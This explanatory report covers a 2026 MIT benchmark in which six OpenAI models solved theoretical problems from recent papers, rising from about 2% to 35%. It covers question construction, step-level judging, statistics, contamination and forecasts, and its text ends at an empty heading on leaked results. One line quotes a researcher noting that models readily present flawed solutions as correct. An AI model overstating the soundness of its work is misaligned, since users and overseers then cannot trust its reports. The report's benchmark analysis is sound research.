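# The 2026 MIT study of AI on theoretical science problems: from 2% to 35% solved

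## What is the MIT study, and what did it find?

In October 2026, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported a steep rise in the share of theoretical problems that AI can solve. These are research questions that people answer by derivation, proof or calculation, without experiments or new data. According to the Argentine newspaper La Nación, the best models tested solved about 2% of these problems in mid-2024 and about 35% in mid-2026.

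The researchers, Neil Thompson, Gabriel Manso and Claudio Mayrink Verdun, drew the problems from recent papers in seven fields: probability, statistics, economics, high-energy physics, gravitation, cosmology and quantum physics. They gave the problems to six OpenAI models: o1, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The models had no internet access.

The two dates in the headline finding refer to the models. The problems come from papers published between December 2025 and May 2026, so nobody could have run this test in mid-2024. The 2% is an old model's score on these new problems, so the rise can't come from later models having faced easier questions.

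The 35% is also limited to the best models tested in the middle of 2026, all from one company, rather than the best models overall. GPT-5.5 was the newest of the six, and by November 2026 Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, was already describing results from its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

### What counts as a theoretical problem

A textbook example from economics illustrates this kind of problem. Two firms sell the same product. Each decides how much to make while taking the other's output as given, and the price falls as total output rises. The problem is to find the price. If the price is *a* − *q*₁ − *q*₂, where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the two outputs, and each unit costs *c* to make, the first firm's profit is (*a* − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − *c*) × *q*₁. This is largest when *q*₁ = (*a* − *c* − *q*₂)/2. The second firm's equation is the same with *q*₁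 and *q*₂ swapped. Solving both equations gives an output of (*a* − *c*)/3 for each firm and a price of (*a* + 2*c*)/3.

Reaching that answer required no data about real firms or prices. A research paper in economic theory might change one assumption, such as by hiding each firm's costs from the other, and work out the new answer, which can take many pages. Finding out how much fares rose after two particular airlines merged, however, requires data.

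In *A Benchmark for Scientific Reasoning*, a talk about the project, Manso (2026) used a recent paper on gravity as an example from physics. The paper adds one term to Einstein's theory, and the question is how large that term's coefficient can be. The model gets the question and the few assumptions that make it precise, and has to derive the limit. The researchers' system excluded papers whose results nobody could reach by reasoning alone, such as literature surveys and work based on simulations.

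Solving the problem doesn't show whether nature contains the extra term. Physicists still need telescopes and particle colliders to find out which of their competing theories describe the world, as Kenneth Chang and Katrina Miller wrote in *AI Has Upended Math. Is Physics Next?* (New York Times, 2026). A model that solves one of these physics problems has correctly worked out what follows from a set of assumptions, but the assumptions may still be false.

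### The models and the test

All six systems are language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text. In the first and longest stage of training, the system repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and an automatic procedure adjusts it after each error. Further training then enables it to follow instructions and answer questions in writing.

A reasoning model is a language model further trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. It writes out intermediate steps, often tries more than one approach, and can go back when a step fails. OpenAI's first reasoning model was o1, the oldest of the six. This training matters a good deal for theoretical problems because a derivation may take dozens of steps, and one wrong sign near the start can spoil the result.

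Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. The 2% and 35% are solve rates, the share of problems a model answers correctly. The MIT team wanted to know whether AI can "independently, blindly, and reliably solve scientific questions it has never seen". It built its own benchmark because Manso saw two faults in the existing evidence. Testers sometimes used material that the models had already seen, and many benchmarks scored only the final answer. In the MIT benchmark, a judge in an automated system examines both the answer and the steps that led to it.

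It is hard to make sure that a model has never seen a question. Kagan-Kans explains that language models train on so much of the internet that if people have discussed a physics problem online, the model may remember the answer. A fair test therefore needs problems that aren't online, and one way to get them is to ask scientists for results they never published. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, did this for a physics benchmark. Contributors had to give up a possible publication or do a small research project specifically for it.

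The MIT team used an easier method that relies on the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training text contains little or nothing. If a paper appears after that date, the model can't have learned the solution from it. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) includes a small example of this approach. In August 2025, the experimenters tested whether GPT-5 could reproduce the main theorem of a new paper on convex optimization, the mathematics of finding the lowest point of bowl-shaped functions. They picked that paper partly because it was too recent to be in GPT-5's training data. They considered it more important that the question itself was new, and they believed the training data held no trace of it either.

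The cutoff alone guarantees only that a paper is new. The paper's question may have been around for years, with partial answers scattered through older work.

The researchers chose papers whose solutions appeared after the training cutoffs of GPT-5.5 and the earlier versions, so they could use the same window of papers for all six models. They also cut off internet access so that the models could not look up the papers.

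### Who did the work

Thompson directs MIT FutureTech, a research group he founded in 2019 to study what drives progress in computing and AI and how that progress affects science and the economy. The group has attracted more than $25 million in funding, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's profile *Neil Thompson*. He is also a principal research scientist at that initiative, which is part of the MIT Sloan School of Management, and at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

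His training overlaps with several of the fields in the study. The MIT Sloan page *Neil Thompson* lists an undergraduate degree in physics, master's degrees in economics, statistics and computer science, and a doctorate in business and public policy. Much of his recent work is about which tasks AI can take over from people. He has described AI as a rising tide that workers can see coming, and has argued that technical capability alone doesn't guarantee widespread job losses. He also signed "We Must Act Now", a statement in which nearly 200 economists and technology leaders warned that AI could transform the economy faster than any earlier technology.

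Manso is a doctoral student in computer science at MIT and a member of FutureTech, where he studies the limits of the most advanced AI systems. Verdun is a research scientist. Of the three, Manso has publicly described the method in the most detail, and Thompson has spoken to the press about what the results might mean.

### How the results became public

Manso first presented the work in June 2026 at Building the Future of AI. The OpenAI Forum, OpenAI's community program, held the event for people from government, national laboratories, universities and industry. On July 21, the Forum streamed a recording of the talk, followed by live questions, according to OpenAI's event page for *A Benchmark for Scientific Reasoning* (2026).

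The figures of 2% and 35% came later, in early October, according to *Trí tuệ nhân tạo bứt phá trong nghiên cứu khoa học*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới. The same week, on October 6, OpenAI released solutions to at least 372 open problems in mathematics, according to Infobae's *El avance matemático de la IA empuja a la ciencia* (2026). Thompson predicted in an interview with Wired magazine that AI's ability to answer many theoretical questions would change completely within a few years. La Nación quoted that interview in mid-October.

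Searches up to early December 2026 found neither a paper by the three authors on this experiment nor the Wired article itself, so it is unclear whether the October results appeared as a journal article, a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) or in some other form. The best public source is Manso's talk for the method and press coverage for the headline numbers.

Press accounts disagree on what the models solved. La Nación describes problems from scientific papers, with solutions that appeared after the models' cutoffs. Báo Mới calls them problems without a solution, which would be a far more dramatic finding because it would mean AI had solved a third of a collection of open questions. Manso's description supports La Nación. The system takes each question from a finished paper and gives the judge an answer key, which the model under test never sees. The problems had therefore already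 been solved, but the model's training text didn't include the papers they came from.

La Nación's opening is also a little misleading because it asks whether AI can solve problems that have challenged scientists for decades. Some of the questions in the set may be that old, but the selection criteria didn't require it. A paper had to be recent, come from a top-ranking institution and contain a result that reasoning alone could reach. Theorists at good universities ordinarily produce such results. Solving a third of these problems is striking, but it is little evidence of whether AI can solve famous long-standing puzzles.

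### Are the talk and the October study the same project?

Neither press report mentions the talk, and Manso didn't give the 2% or the 35% in it. That the two belong together is an inference, though a fairly safe one:

- Manso presented the benchmark as joint work with Verdun and Thompson, the same three people whom La Nación names.
- Both cover seven fields. Manso named only quantum physics and general relativity aloud, and each has a counterpart in La Nación's list.
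- Both use papers from after the models' knowledge cutoff to compare generations of OpenAI models, and o3 and GPT-5.5 appear in both.
- In the talk, GPT-5.5 fully solved about 47% of the papers in quantum physics and about 22% in general relativity. An overall figure of 35% would fit comfortably between them.

The timing fits as well. The window for papers closed in May 2026, and Manso was showing results in June.

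The October study may not have used the same number of papers as the one described in the talk. Manso spoke of 260, while La Nación and Báo Mới give no number. The researchers may have added or dropped papers over the summer, or changed how they scored the answers. Details from the talk are therefore good evidence of how the October study worked, but weaker evidence of its exact numbers.

### The connection to OpenAI

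OpenAI made all six models and hosted the talk. Its event page for the July session listed two speakers, Manso and Chris Nicholson of OpenAI's global affairs staff, and about 15 minutes for audience questions.

Testing successive OpenAI models makes progress over two years easy to follow. But the results can't show whether a model from Google or Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI's at any point, or whether other companies' models improved at the same speed.

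In the talk, Manso suggested that laboratories set aside money for work of this kind, on top of what they already spend on AI assistants for individual scientists. A full attempt at one question took about 20 minutes, which he compared with the hours, days or weeks a person would need. It cost roughly $5 in tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill. He also considered running the system on every 2025 paper in the same seven categories, about 40,000 of them. At $5 each, the attempts alone would cost around $200,000. OpenAI, which hosted the talk, sells tokens, so his recommendation deserves more caution than the measurements do.

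Manso disclosed no funding, model access or other support from OpenAI in the talk, and the press reports mention none.

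## How were the problems made and the answers judged?

For each paper, the MIT researchers' system produced a question, gave it and its underlying assumptions to an OpenAI model, and had another model grade the answer. Manso described these stages in his talk.

### Choosing the papers

The team randomly sampled at least 30 papers per field from arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post work, usually before peer review. The 260 papers in the talk average about 37 per field.

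The team accepted only the first version of each paper. Papers also had to come from a top-ranking institution, which Manso called a proxy for trust because many papers on arXiv may be wrong. The answer key comes from the paper, so if the paper contains an error, a model that derives the correct result is marked wrong.

Manso didn't explain the first-version rule, but it was probably meant to exclude revisions of older papers. A revision posted in February 2026 has a new date, but its theorem may have been online since 2023, and the model may have trained on it. The drawback is that referees and other readers have had the least time to correct a first version. Filtering by institution probably removes some of the bad papers, though people at top universities post mistakes too.

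An automatic stage, the screener, then removed papers whose results need more than reasoning. These included meta-analyses, which pool the data from earlier studies.

Manso mentioned no filter for difficulty, though some benchmarks have one. For *SciDocBench* (2026), which tests how well models understand scientific documents, the researchers gave each candidate question to four leading models and threw out any that all four got fully right. This removes easy questions but makes the scores depend partly on which models did the screening. If the MIT team had no such step, its solve rate is easier to interpret, as an estimate of the share of eligible papers whose question a given model can answer.

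### From a paper to a question

The screener also produced two packages for each paper that passed. The model under test received the question-and-premise package, which contained a question drawn from the paper and the definitions and assumptions needed to answer it. Only the judge received the other package.

The question had to be one an expert could have asked before the paper existed, and it had to reveal very little about the answer. The question from the gravity paper, "How large can the coefficient be?", passes, but "Show that the coefficient can't exceed 2" would fail because it contains the result.

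At first the researchers sent the model only the question, which worked badly. A question on its own could be so broad, or fit so many different areas, that the model failed to identify the intended problem. This could happen with the gravity question, because the limit on the coefficient depends on what a physicist requires of the theory. Requiring that small disturbances die out may give a different limit from requiring agreement with measured planetary orbits. A model that picks the wrong requirement could do everything else right and still miss the paper's answer.

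So the researchers added premises, which Manso described as the minimum setup that makes the question well posed, meaning it has one definite answer. The gravity question had three premises.

Finding that minimum takes some work. Mathematicians often leave assumptions out of a theorem's statement and mention them elsewhere in the paper or only imply them, which is a difficulty for *LemmaBench* (2026), a benchmark built from results in mathematics papers. For example, a mathematician might state on page 3 that every function in the paper is smooth, and a theorem on page 20 might be false without that assumption. One of LemmaBench's methods is to give a language model everything in the paper before the theorem and have it extract the relevant definitions and assumptions. Another is to search the paper for paragraphs about each object in the theorem and have a model extract the definitions from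 those. Manso didn't say how the MIT screener finds its premises, or whether a person checks them.

If a package leaves out a premise, the question may have several reasonable answers, and the judge will accept only the paper's. Physicists who re-graded six physics benchmarks found ambiguous definitions among the reasons for models' low scores, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*

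Ambiguity is also easy to miss. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests language models on questions from recent mathematics papers. A model checks that each question makes sense without the paper, and then a person reviews it. People review the questions again after the tested models have answered, because the answers sometimes reveal an ambiguity that the first reviewer missed.

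Too many premises, by contrast, make a problem too easy. In much theoretical work, the hard part is finding the right intermediate quantity or seeing which simplification is safe, so a package that supplies either one leaves only routine calculation. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to extract the background and central question from a paper's introduction. The prompt explicitly permits facts and definitions of the kind a researcher would see before proposing a theory, but excludes anything that overlaps with the paper's own reasoning or hypotheses.

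The MIT team followed the same principle. Manso said the premises contain no hints about the answer. This must be hard to achieve in practice, because even a plain definition can be a hint if the paper's main idea was to define that quantity.

### What the model had to work with

The tested model saw only its own package and had no internet access. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) gives a good reason for blocking access. It tested whether seven agents (models that use tools to take many steps on their own) could rediscover recent solutions. The agents rarely succeeded without the web, and with live access they mostly retrieved the published solutions.

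The model had 22 checking tools, which the MIT researchers had built to run locally. As it worked, it could submit a step to a tool and get back a result of correct, incorrect or inconclusive. Manso didn't list the tools, but a typical one might check whether two formulas are equal. When a check was inconclusive, the system flagged the step as a gap. This showed the judge where the tools had failed to confirm the reasoning, though the step wasn't necessarily wrong.

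The scores therefore measure a model working with checking tools, and the same model might do worse without them. The tools could also explain part of the difference between older and newer models, if the newer ones use them better. Manso reported no comparison of runs with and without the tools.

Another test condition is reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model works on a problem before it answers. The transcript of the talk gives the setting for GPT-5.5 as "X-Hair", almost certainly a mishearing of "xhigh", OpenAI's label for a very high level. Manso gave no settings for the older models. He also didn't say how many attempts each model had at each problem, which can change a score a good deal, because a model that needs only one success in five tries will solve more problems than it would with a single try.

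### The judging rule

The model had to return a solution with its reasoning. The judge received both, including any gaps in the reasoning, along with the question and its own package. Manso called the judge a model but didn't name it.

The judge's package contains an answer key and a grading context. The answer key lists what Manso calls commitments, which any valid solution must satisfy. The gravity problem had two, and a solution had to meet both to count as 100% correct. The grading context helps the judge follow the derivation. It contains the steps required to reach the answer, alternative routes the judge should accept, and traps a model might fall into because its training biases it strongly toward a particular answer.

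According to the OpenAI Forum's summary of the talk, the system judges "whether a model reaches the right answer through the right reasoning". A full solve therefore seems to require a solution that meets every commitment and whose steps are sound. The model doesn't have to reproduce the paper's derivation, because there is often more than one way to reach a result.

Partly correct solutions still earn credit in a separate "mean quality" score. Manso gave no formula for this score. He also didn't say whether a single bad step always rules out a full solve, though such a rule would fit his insistence that the model reach the answer in the right way.

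He reads the steps because, as he told the press in remarks that La Nación quoted, a model can very easily present its answer as correct, and doubts begin only when someone goes through the complete solution.

### A worked example

Manso showed the gravity paper's premises and commitments but didn't read them out, so the following problem is invented as an illustration. It extends the textbook case of the two competing firms.

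Suppose a new paper asks what happens when neither firm knows the other's costs. Each firm pays either 30 or 50 for every unit it makes, and the paper's result is that the price will be 60 on average. The question for the model is "What is the average price?", and the package adds three premises:

1. The price equals 100 minus the two firms' total output.
2. Each firm's unit cost is 30 or 50 with equal probability, independently of the other's. A firm knows its own cost, but only these odds for its rival.
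3. The firms choose their outputs at the same time, and each tries to make its expected profit as large as possible.

The judge's answer key has one commitment, that the average price is 60. The grading context includes a required step, letting a firm's output depend on its own cost, and a trap, treating both firms as if they had the average cost of 40 and using the textbook formula.

Here is a correct solution. The firms are in the same position, so each has the same average output, *m*. A firm with cost *c* that makes *q* units expects a profit of (100 − *q* − *m* − *c*) × *q*. That profit is largest when *q* = (100 − *m* − *c*)/2. Since the average cost is 40, averaging both sides gives *m* = (100 − *m* − 40)/2, so *m* = 20. A firm with a cost of 30 makes 25 units, and a firm with a cost of 50 makes 15. The average price is 100 − 20 − 20 = 60. The answer matches the key and every step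 holds, so the judge should record a full solve.

A model that falls into the trap treats the average cost, 40, as the known cost of both firms and puts it into the textbook formula, which gives a price of (100 + 2 × 40)/3 = 60.

The final number is right, but the model has solved a different problem. No firm in the question has a cost of 40, and neither firm knows the other's cost. A benchmark that compares only final answers would count this as solved. Under the MIT rule as Manso described it, the judge should not count it as fully solved, though it might still earn partial credit.

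The shortcut gets the right number here only because a firm's best output changes in a straight line with its cost, so the highs and lows cancel out. It would give the wrong average profit. With a cost of 40, each firm would make 20 units and earn 20 on each, for a profit of 400. In the actual problem, a low-cost firm expects to earn 25 × 25 = 625 and a high-cost firm 15 × 15 = 225, which averages 425. If the paper had also included profits, the answer key could include 425 as a second commitment, and the shortcut would fail without anyone having to read the derivation.

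The same problem shows how a single premise can change the answer. If the problem didn't say that the firms choose "at the same time", a model could reasonably assume that one firm chooses first and the other sees its choice, which gives an average price of 55. Both 55 and 60 would then be defensible, but only 60 would match the answer key.

An extra premise can do as much harm. If the package said that each firm makes 20 units on average, the model would only have to subtract 40 from 100.

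### Why a derivation is harder to grade than a number

A simple program can mark a final answer of 60 by comparing it with the key. Marking the derivation means checking every step, and many of those steps won't appear in the paper if the model used a different method.

A step can also go wrong in several ways. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model referee a paper for a mathematics journal and report where it finds problems such as unjustified steps, false claims, gaps in reasoning and miscomputed quantities. Redoing the arithmetic will expose a miscomputed quantity. Gaps are harder to judge because all written mathematics skips something, and whether that is acceptable depends on how obvious the missing argument is.

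The two-firm problem has a borderline case of this kind. Suppose a model also uses a cost of 40 for both firms, but explains that this gives the right average price because a firm's best output is a linear function of its cost and its rival's expected output. That solution is valid, and only the explanation distinguishes it from the flawed one. Without the explanation, the judge has to decide whether the model skipped a step or made an error, and may not be able to tell from the text.

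*LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) uses a prompt in which the judge decides only whether the final answer follows from the derivation shown, regardless of whether the answer is correct. A bare answer or a recalled formula with no working counts as an insufficient derivation. The judge ignores harmless typos, skipped steps that involve no contradiction, and slips the model corrects before the end.

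The shortcut with a cost of 40 would probably pass this check, because its flaw is in the starting assumption, and 60 does follow from that assumption. An answer can therefore be correct and consistent with the model's working even though the derivation is invalid. To catch this, a judge needs to know something about the problem itself, and the MIT team's list of traps should help.

The list of required steps comes from one paper's solution, and it could lead to grading errors. A judge that follows it too strictly will mark down a model that found a shorter proof, unless that proof is among the accepted routes. If the judge is too lenient, it will pass a fluent argument with a gap in its reasoning.

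Researchers usually test a judge by having experts mark some of the same answers. For *SciDocBench*, a human expert reviewed 100 responses without knowing which model had written them or how the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had rated them. The expert and the judge gave the same rating (incorrect, partial or correct) 92% of the time. Manso reported no such comparison for the MIT judge. The *SciDocBench* result can't substitute for one, because checking a long derivation is a different task from marking answers to questions about a document.

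### Recent papers or expert-written problems

Many other science benchmarks use problems that experts write by hand. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such benchmark, from OpenAI. Doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors wrote and verified its research problems, each representing part of a larger research task. Medalists from international science olympiads wrote another set of problems for the benchmark.

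Experts have much more control over the wording. They can rewrite a question until it has one answer, choose an answer that is easy to check, and use an unpublished result. Raju's contributors used unpublished results for his physics benchmark, with problems that take leading physicists about a day, according to Kagan-Kans.

Having experts write the questions is slow, and it affects which problems end up in the test, because people tend to pick problems that make good test questions. OpenAI itself lists the focus on "constrained, expert-written problems" among the limitations of FrontierScience, which has more than 700 questions. A random sample of papers covers whatever theorists were working on, including awkward problems that nobody would choose for an exam.

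Researchers also post thousands of papers on arXiv every month, which *Beyond Benchmarks* points out lets testers keep adding new problems. When a model with a later knowledge cutoff comes out, the MIT team could draw a new sample and run the same system again. To do the same, Raju would have to ask his colleagues for more unpublished results.

The MIT researchers depend on an automatic stage to turn papers into clear questions. MathArena also uses papers, but its human reviewers check that each question is unambiguous, non-trivial and interesting. These last two checks matter because a model may be able to answer a new paper's question from older work. Manso described no equivalent to them in the MIT system.

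## What do 2% and 35% measure, and how fast was the rise?

The 2% is almost certainly the score of o1, the oldest of the six models, and the 35% that of GPT-5.5, the newest. Both figures appear to be the percentage of papers whose question the model solved completely, so a nearly correct solution counts as a failure.

The press accounts give no overall figures for the other four models, but Manso said in his talk that the share of fully solved papers rose about fivefold from o3 to GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 solved 35%, o3 solved roughly 7%.

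| Model | Release | Papers fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | September 2024 (preview), December 2024 (full version) | about 2% (inferred) |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 7% (estimated) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | no figure |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | no figure |
| GPT-5.4 | early 2026 | no figure |
| GPT-5.5 | about April 2026 | about 35% (inferred) |

The GPT-5 date appears in *InquiTree* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on research drawn from papers. The GPT-5.5 date fits Manso's remark that the improvement since o3 took 12 months.

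### Which model scored 2%?

La Nación dates the 2% to mid-2024, but none of the six models was publicly available then. OpenAI's best public model that summer was GPT-4o, which isn't on the newspaper's list.

The 2% is presumably o1's score. It can't be o3's, because five times 2% is only 10%, and GPT-5.5 solved 22% even in general relativity. The models after o3 presumably did better than o3. The researchers may also have tested GPT-4o and the press left it out, but it seems more likely that the date was loosely rounded.

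If so, the rise was faster than it appears from the headline. GPT-5.5 came out about 19 months after the o1 preview and about 16 months after the full version of o1.

Some of the improvement may have come from more recent training data. According to *InquiTree*, GPT-5's training data ended on September 30, 2024, 14 months before the first of the MIT papers. A paper from early 2026 might use a technique published in mid-2025. GPT-5 would have to derive that technique, while the training data of a model with a later cutoff might include it. This could help a newer model even if no answers had leaked into its training data.

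### Seventeen times better, or 33 points better

The rise from 2% to 35% can be described in three ways. The newest model solved about 17.5 times as many problems as the oldest, an increase of 33 percentage points. The share of problems the best model failed to solve fell from 98% to 65%, a drop of about a third.

The ratio is large mainly because the starting score is so low. For the 260 papers from the talk, 35% is 91 problems and 2% is about five. If o1 had solved one more problem, the ratio would have been 15, and if it had solved one fewer, 23, though all three scores round to 2%. The gain in percentage points would barely have changed in either case.

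The 260 papers are also only a sample of the eligible ones, and a different sample would have given somewhat different scores. The usual measure of this sampling error, for a solve rate *p* on *n* problems, is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which is about 3 percentage points when *p* = 0.35 and *n* = 260. The conventional 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 5.8 points either way, so the 35% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 29% to 41%.

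That formula works badly for very small counts. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives about 0.8% to 4.4% for five solved problems out of 260.

These ranges are far apart, so luck in the choice of papers can't explain the rise. But luck greatly affects the ratio, since 35% is 44 times the low end of the range for the 2% score (0.8%) and only 8 times the high end (4.4%). The rise of about 33 points is therefore a much more reliable figure than the 17-fold increase.

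If the October study used only 210 papers, the fewest possible with at least 30 in each field, the margin of error on the 35% would be 6.5 points. None of these margins accounts for leaked answers or faulty grading, which could distort the score no matter how many papers the study used.

### Complete and partial solutions

From o3 to GPT-5.5, the mean quality score, which gives partial credit, almost doubled, while the share of problems fully solved rose fivefold.

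Those two results are easy to reconcile if a full solve requires several things to go right at once, because a model's chance of a full solve then rises by a larger factor than its chance of getting each part right. For example, if an answer key has two commitments and a model's chance of meeting each one doubles from 35% to 70%, its chance of meeting both rises from 12% to 49%, about fourfold, assuming the chances are independent. With three commitments, it rises from 4% to 34%, or eightfold.

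Manso had expected the results to improve gradually between the two models. Instead, he said, the most common outcome "flipped". He didn't name the two outcomes, but he presumably meant that o3 usually failed and GPT-5.5 usually solved all or most of a problem. He said that when GPT-5.5 missed the full solution, it still recovered most of the results.

A scale that counts only complete solutions misses partial progress. It would probably have made o3 look less useful than it was, and it makes the later jump look more sudden.

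### Do some fields really do better?

GPT-5.5 scored 47% in quantum physics and 22% in general relativity. Manso called this a big gap and suggested that scientists use such numbers to decide where to rely on AI and where to supervise it more closely.

The samples are small for comparing fields. With 37 papers per field, the average given in the talk, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way for quantum physics and 13 for general relativity. A simple comparison puts the true gap between the two anywhere from about 4 to 46 points.

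Even that comparison may overstate the evidence that the two fields differ, because Manso probably picked them as the highest and lowest of the seven, though he didn't say so. If GPT-5.5 had a 35% probability of solving each problem in every field, and each field had 37 papers, the top and bottom fields would still differ by about 21 points on average by chance alone. A gap of 25 points or more would occur about one time in four.

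The two published figures are weak evidence that quantum physics is easier for these models than general relativity. It may well be, but the difference could also be noise. The other five fields have no separate figures, so the public results don't show whether the economists' problems were easier than the physicists'.

It is also unclear whether the 35% is an average over fields, with each field counting equally, or over problems, with fields that have more papers counting more. The difference is probably small. If the 35% is an average over fields, the five fields other than quantum physics and general relativity must also average about 35%. Suppose each of them scored exactly that. In the most uneven sample of 260 papers with at least 30 per field, one field would have 80. The average over problems would be about 37% if that field were quantum physics, and between 32% and 33% if it were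 general relativity.

### Thirty-five percent of what?

A solve rate counts problems rather than hours, and a job includes many other tasks. Suppose a theorist spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week on derivations, and AI can do 35% of them. If those derivations take as long on average as the rest, the theorist saves at most 3.5 hours, or about 9% of the week. If AI mostly solves the shorter ones, the saving is smaller.

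The theorist also has to work out which answers are right, because a new problem has no answer key. At a solve rate of 35%, there are nearly two failed attempts for every complete solution. At roughly $5 an attempt, a complete solution costs about $14 on average, not counting the time spent checking. Whether AI saves time depends heavily on how hard it is to spot the failures.

Checking already takes up scientists' time. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), including Thompson, surveyed more than 600 scientists and analyzed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI, but also a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI output. As some stages of research get easier, the delays move to later ones.

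The same study also gives a reason not to treat 35% as an upper limit on AI's usefulness. Scientists use language models for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and the MIT benchmark measures none of these. A theorist whose problems all fall in the unsolved 65% could still save a lot of time on these tasks.

### Thompson's forecast

Thompson told Wired to expect a complete change in what AI can solve within a few years. Báo Mới reports a stronger version, that AI will fully answer many difficult academic questions in that time. Neither version gives a solve rate or a year, so the forecast would be hard to disprove. One way to test it is to pick a demanding threshold, such as 90% on problems of the same kind, and calculate when models would reach it if progress continued at the same pace.

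"The same pace" needs a definition, because a solve rate can't rise above 100%. A common choice is to use the odds, the number of problems solved for each one unsolved. The odds are 2/98, or about 0.02, at 2% and 35/65, or about 0.54, at 35%. The natural logarithms of these odds, called log-odds, are −3.89 and −0.62. Using the press's dates, the log-odds rose by 3.27 in two years, or 1.64 a year, so the odds multiplied by about 5.1 each year.

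A solve rate of 90% means odds of 9, with a logarithm of 2.20. That is 2.82 above the 2026 level, and a rise of that size would take about 1.7 years at 1.64 per year. On this calculation, the best models would solve 73% of such problems by mid-2027 and 90% by about March 2028, which would fit Thompson's "few years".

Correcting the start date makes the projected date for reaching 90% earlier. If the rise took 19 months, from September 2024 to April 2026, the log-odds grew by about 2.1 a year, and the models would reach 90% around September 2027. The projection also depends on the sampling error in the 2%. On the press's dates, the models would take 1.3 years from mid-2026 to reach 90% if the true starting rate was 0.8%, and 2.3 years if it was 4.4%.

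The bigger weakness is the choice of curve. Any number of curves pass through two points, and each gives a different date. Here are three simple ones, all going from 2% in mid-2024 to 35% in mid-2026:

| What stays constant each year | Solve rate in mid-2027 | Date of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 16.5 percentage points | about 52% | late 2029 |
| Odds multiply by 5.1 | 73% | about March 2028 |
| Solve rate multiplies by 4.2 | above 100%, which is impossible | early 2027 |

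A curve that rises steeply and then levels off at 50% could pass through the same two points and would never reach 90%.

The estimated solve rate of 7% for o3 gives a little evidence about the shape of the rise. On the corrected dates, o3 came out 7 months into the 19-month rise. A steady gain in percentage points would have put it at about 14%, and steady growth in the odds at about 6%, which is much closer to the estimate. But multiplying the solve rate by a constant factor each month also gives about 6%, so the estimate fits both curves about equally well. And if the researchers tested the December version of o1, a steady gain in points would give 10% and the other two curves about 4%, so the estimate would be midway between them. The scores of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 would be a much better test.

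All of these calculations also assume that whatever drove the improvement will continue. Some of the improvement may have come from letting models work longer on each problem, and cost limits how far a laboratory can extend that time.

### Are the remaining problems harder?

The problems that GPT-5.5 solved were presumably the easier ones, at least for a language model. Some of the others may need only a longer calculation, which the next model can do more reliably. Others may need an idea that no existing method suggests. If problems that need a new idea make up much of the remaining 65%, progress will slow more than the log-odds calculation implies. Any unclear questions or wrong answer keys would also keep even a perfect model from scoring 100%.

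Solve rates depend on the choice of problems. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) tests models on 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than any in the MIT study, had the highest average solve rate, 14.0%. The best of the full-size open models, whose weights anyone can download, reached 6.7%.

That 14% is less than half of GPT-5.5's rate on the MIT problems. Problems usually stay unresolved in the literature because people have tried and failed to solve them or because nobody knows how to start, while every MIT problem already had a published answer. The 14% is therefore a poor guide to how quickly models will solve the remaining MIT problems.

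Suvrat Raju's physics benchmark, built from unpublished results, is a closer comparison because people had solved those problems too. Leading models solved about 60% of them in preliminary results in September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of the full set soon afterward, as Kagan-Kans reported.

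## Could leaked answers or faulty grading have distorted the score?

Both could have distorted the score. GPT-5.5's 35% is too high if answers leaked into its training text, the premises gave answers away or the judge passed bad derivations, and too low if questions were unclear or answer keys were wrong. The score is probably too low, but the evidence for that is indirect because it comes from other benchmarks, in which experts found a great many faulty questions.

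### Could GPT-5.5 have seen the answers?

Contamination means a test problem's answer is in the model's training text, so the model can recall it instead of working it out. To prevent this, the MIT researchers blocked internet access and used only papers that appeared after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

The internet block looks solid, since even the checking tools ran locally. The other safeguard relies on dates that OpenAI supplies:

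| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Time before the first MIT papers |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | October 1, 2023 | 26 months |
| o3 | June 1, 2024 | 18 months |
| GPT-5 | September 30, 2024 | 14 months |
| GPT-5.1 | September 30, 2024 | 14 months |
| GPT-5.4 | August 31, 2025 | 3 months |
| GPT-5.5 | December 1, 2025 | none |

OpenAI gives the date for o3 on its developer site, which has similar pages for *o1*, *GPT-5*, *GPT-5.4* and *GPT-5.5*. The date for GPT-5.1 comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* by Vivalt (2026), which tested whether language models can predict the results of economic experiments.

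GPT-5.5's cutoff is the first day of the month in which the MIT papers begin, so there is no gap between the two. Vivalt left a one-month gap by testing GPT-5.5 only on papers whose results first appeared in January 2026 or later.

A margin is useful because training continues after the cutoff, and a company may use newer text in the later stages. GPT-5.5 came out around April 2026, so OpenAI could still have been training it during most of the period that the MIT papers cover.

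Outsiders can't easily check the official cutoff date. In *Stealth Model Swap?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported that GPT-5.5 gave its own cutoff as June 2024, and a staff member promised to look into the mismatch. Models are poor at describing themselves, so this answer is weak evidence that the published date is wrong, and asking the model doesn't confirm the date either.

### Results that get out before the paper

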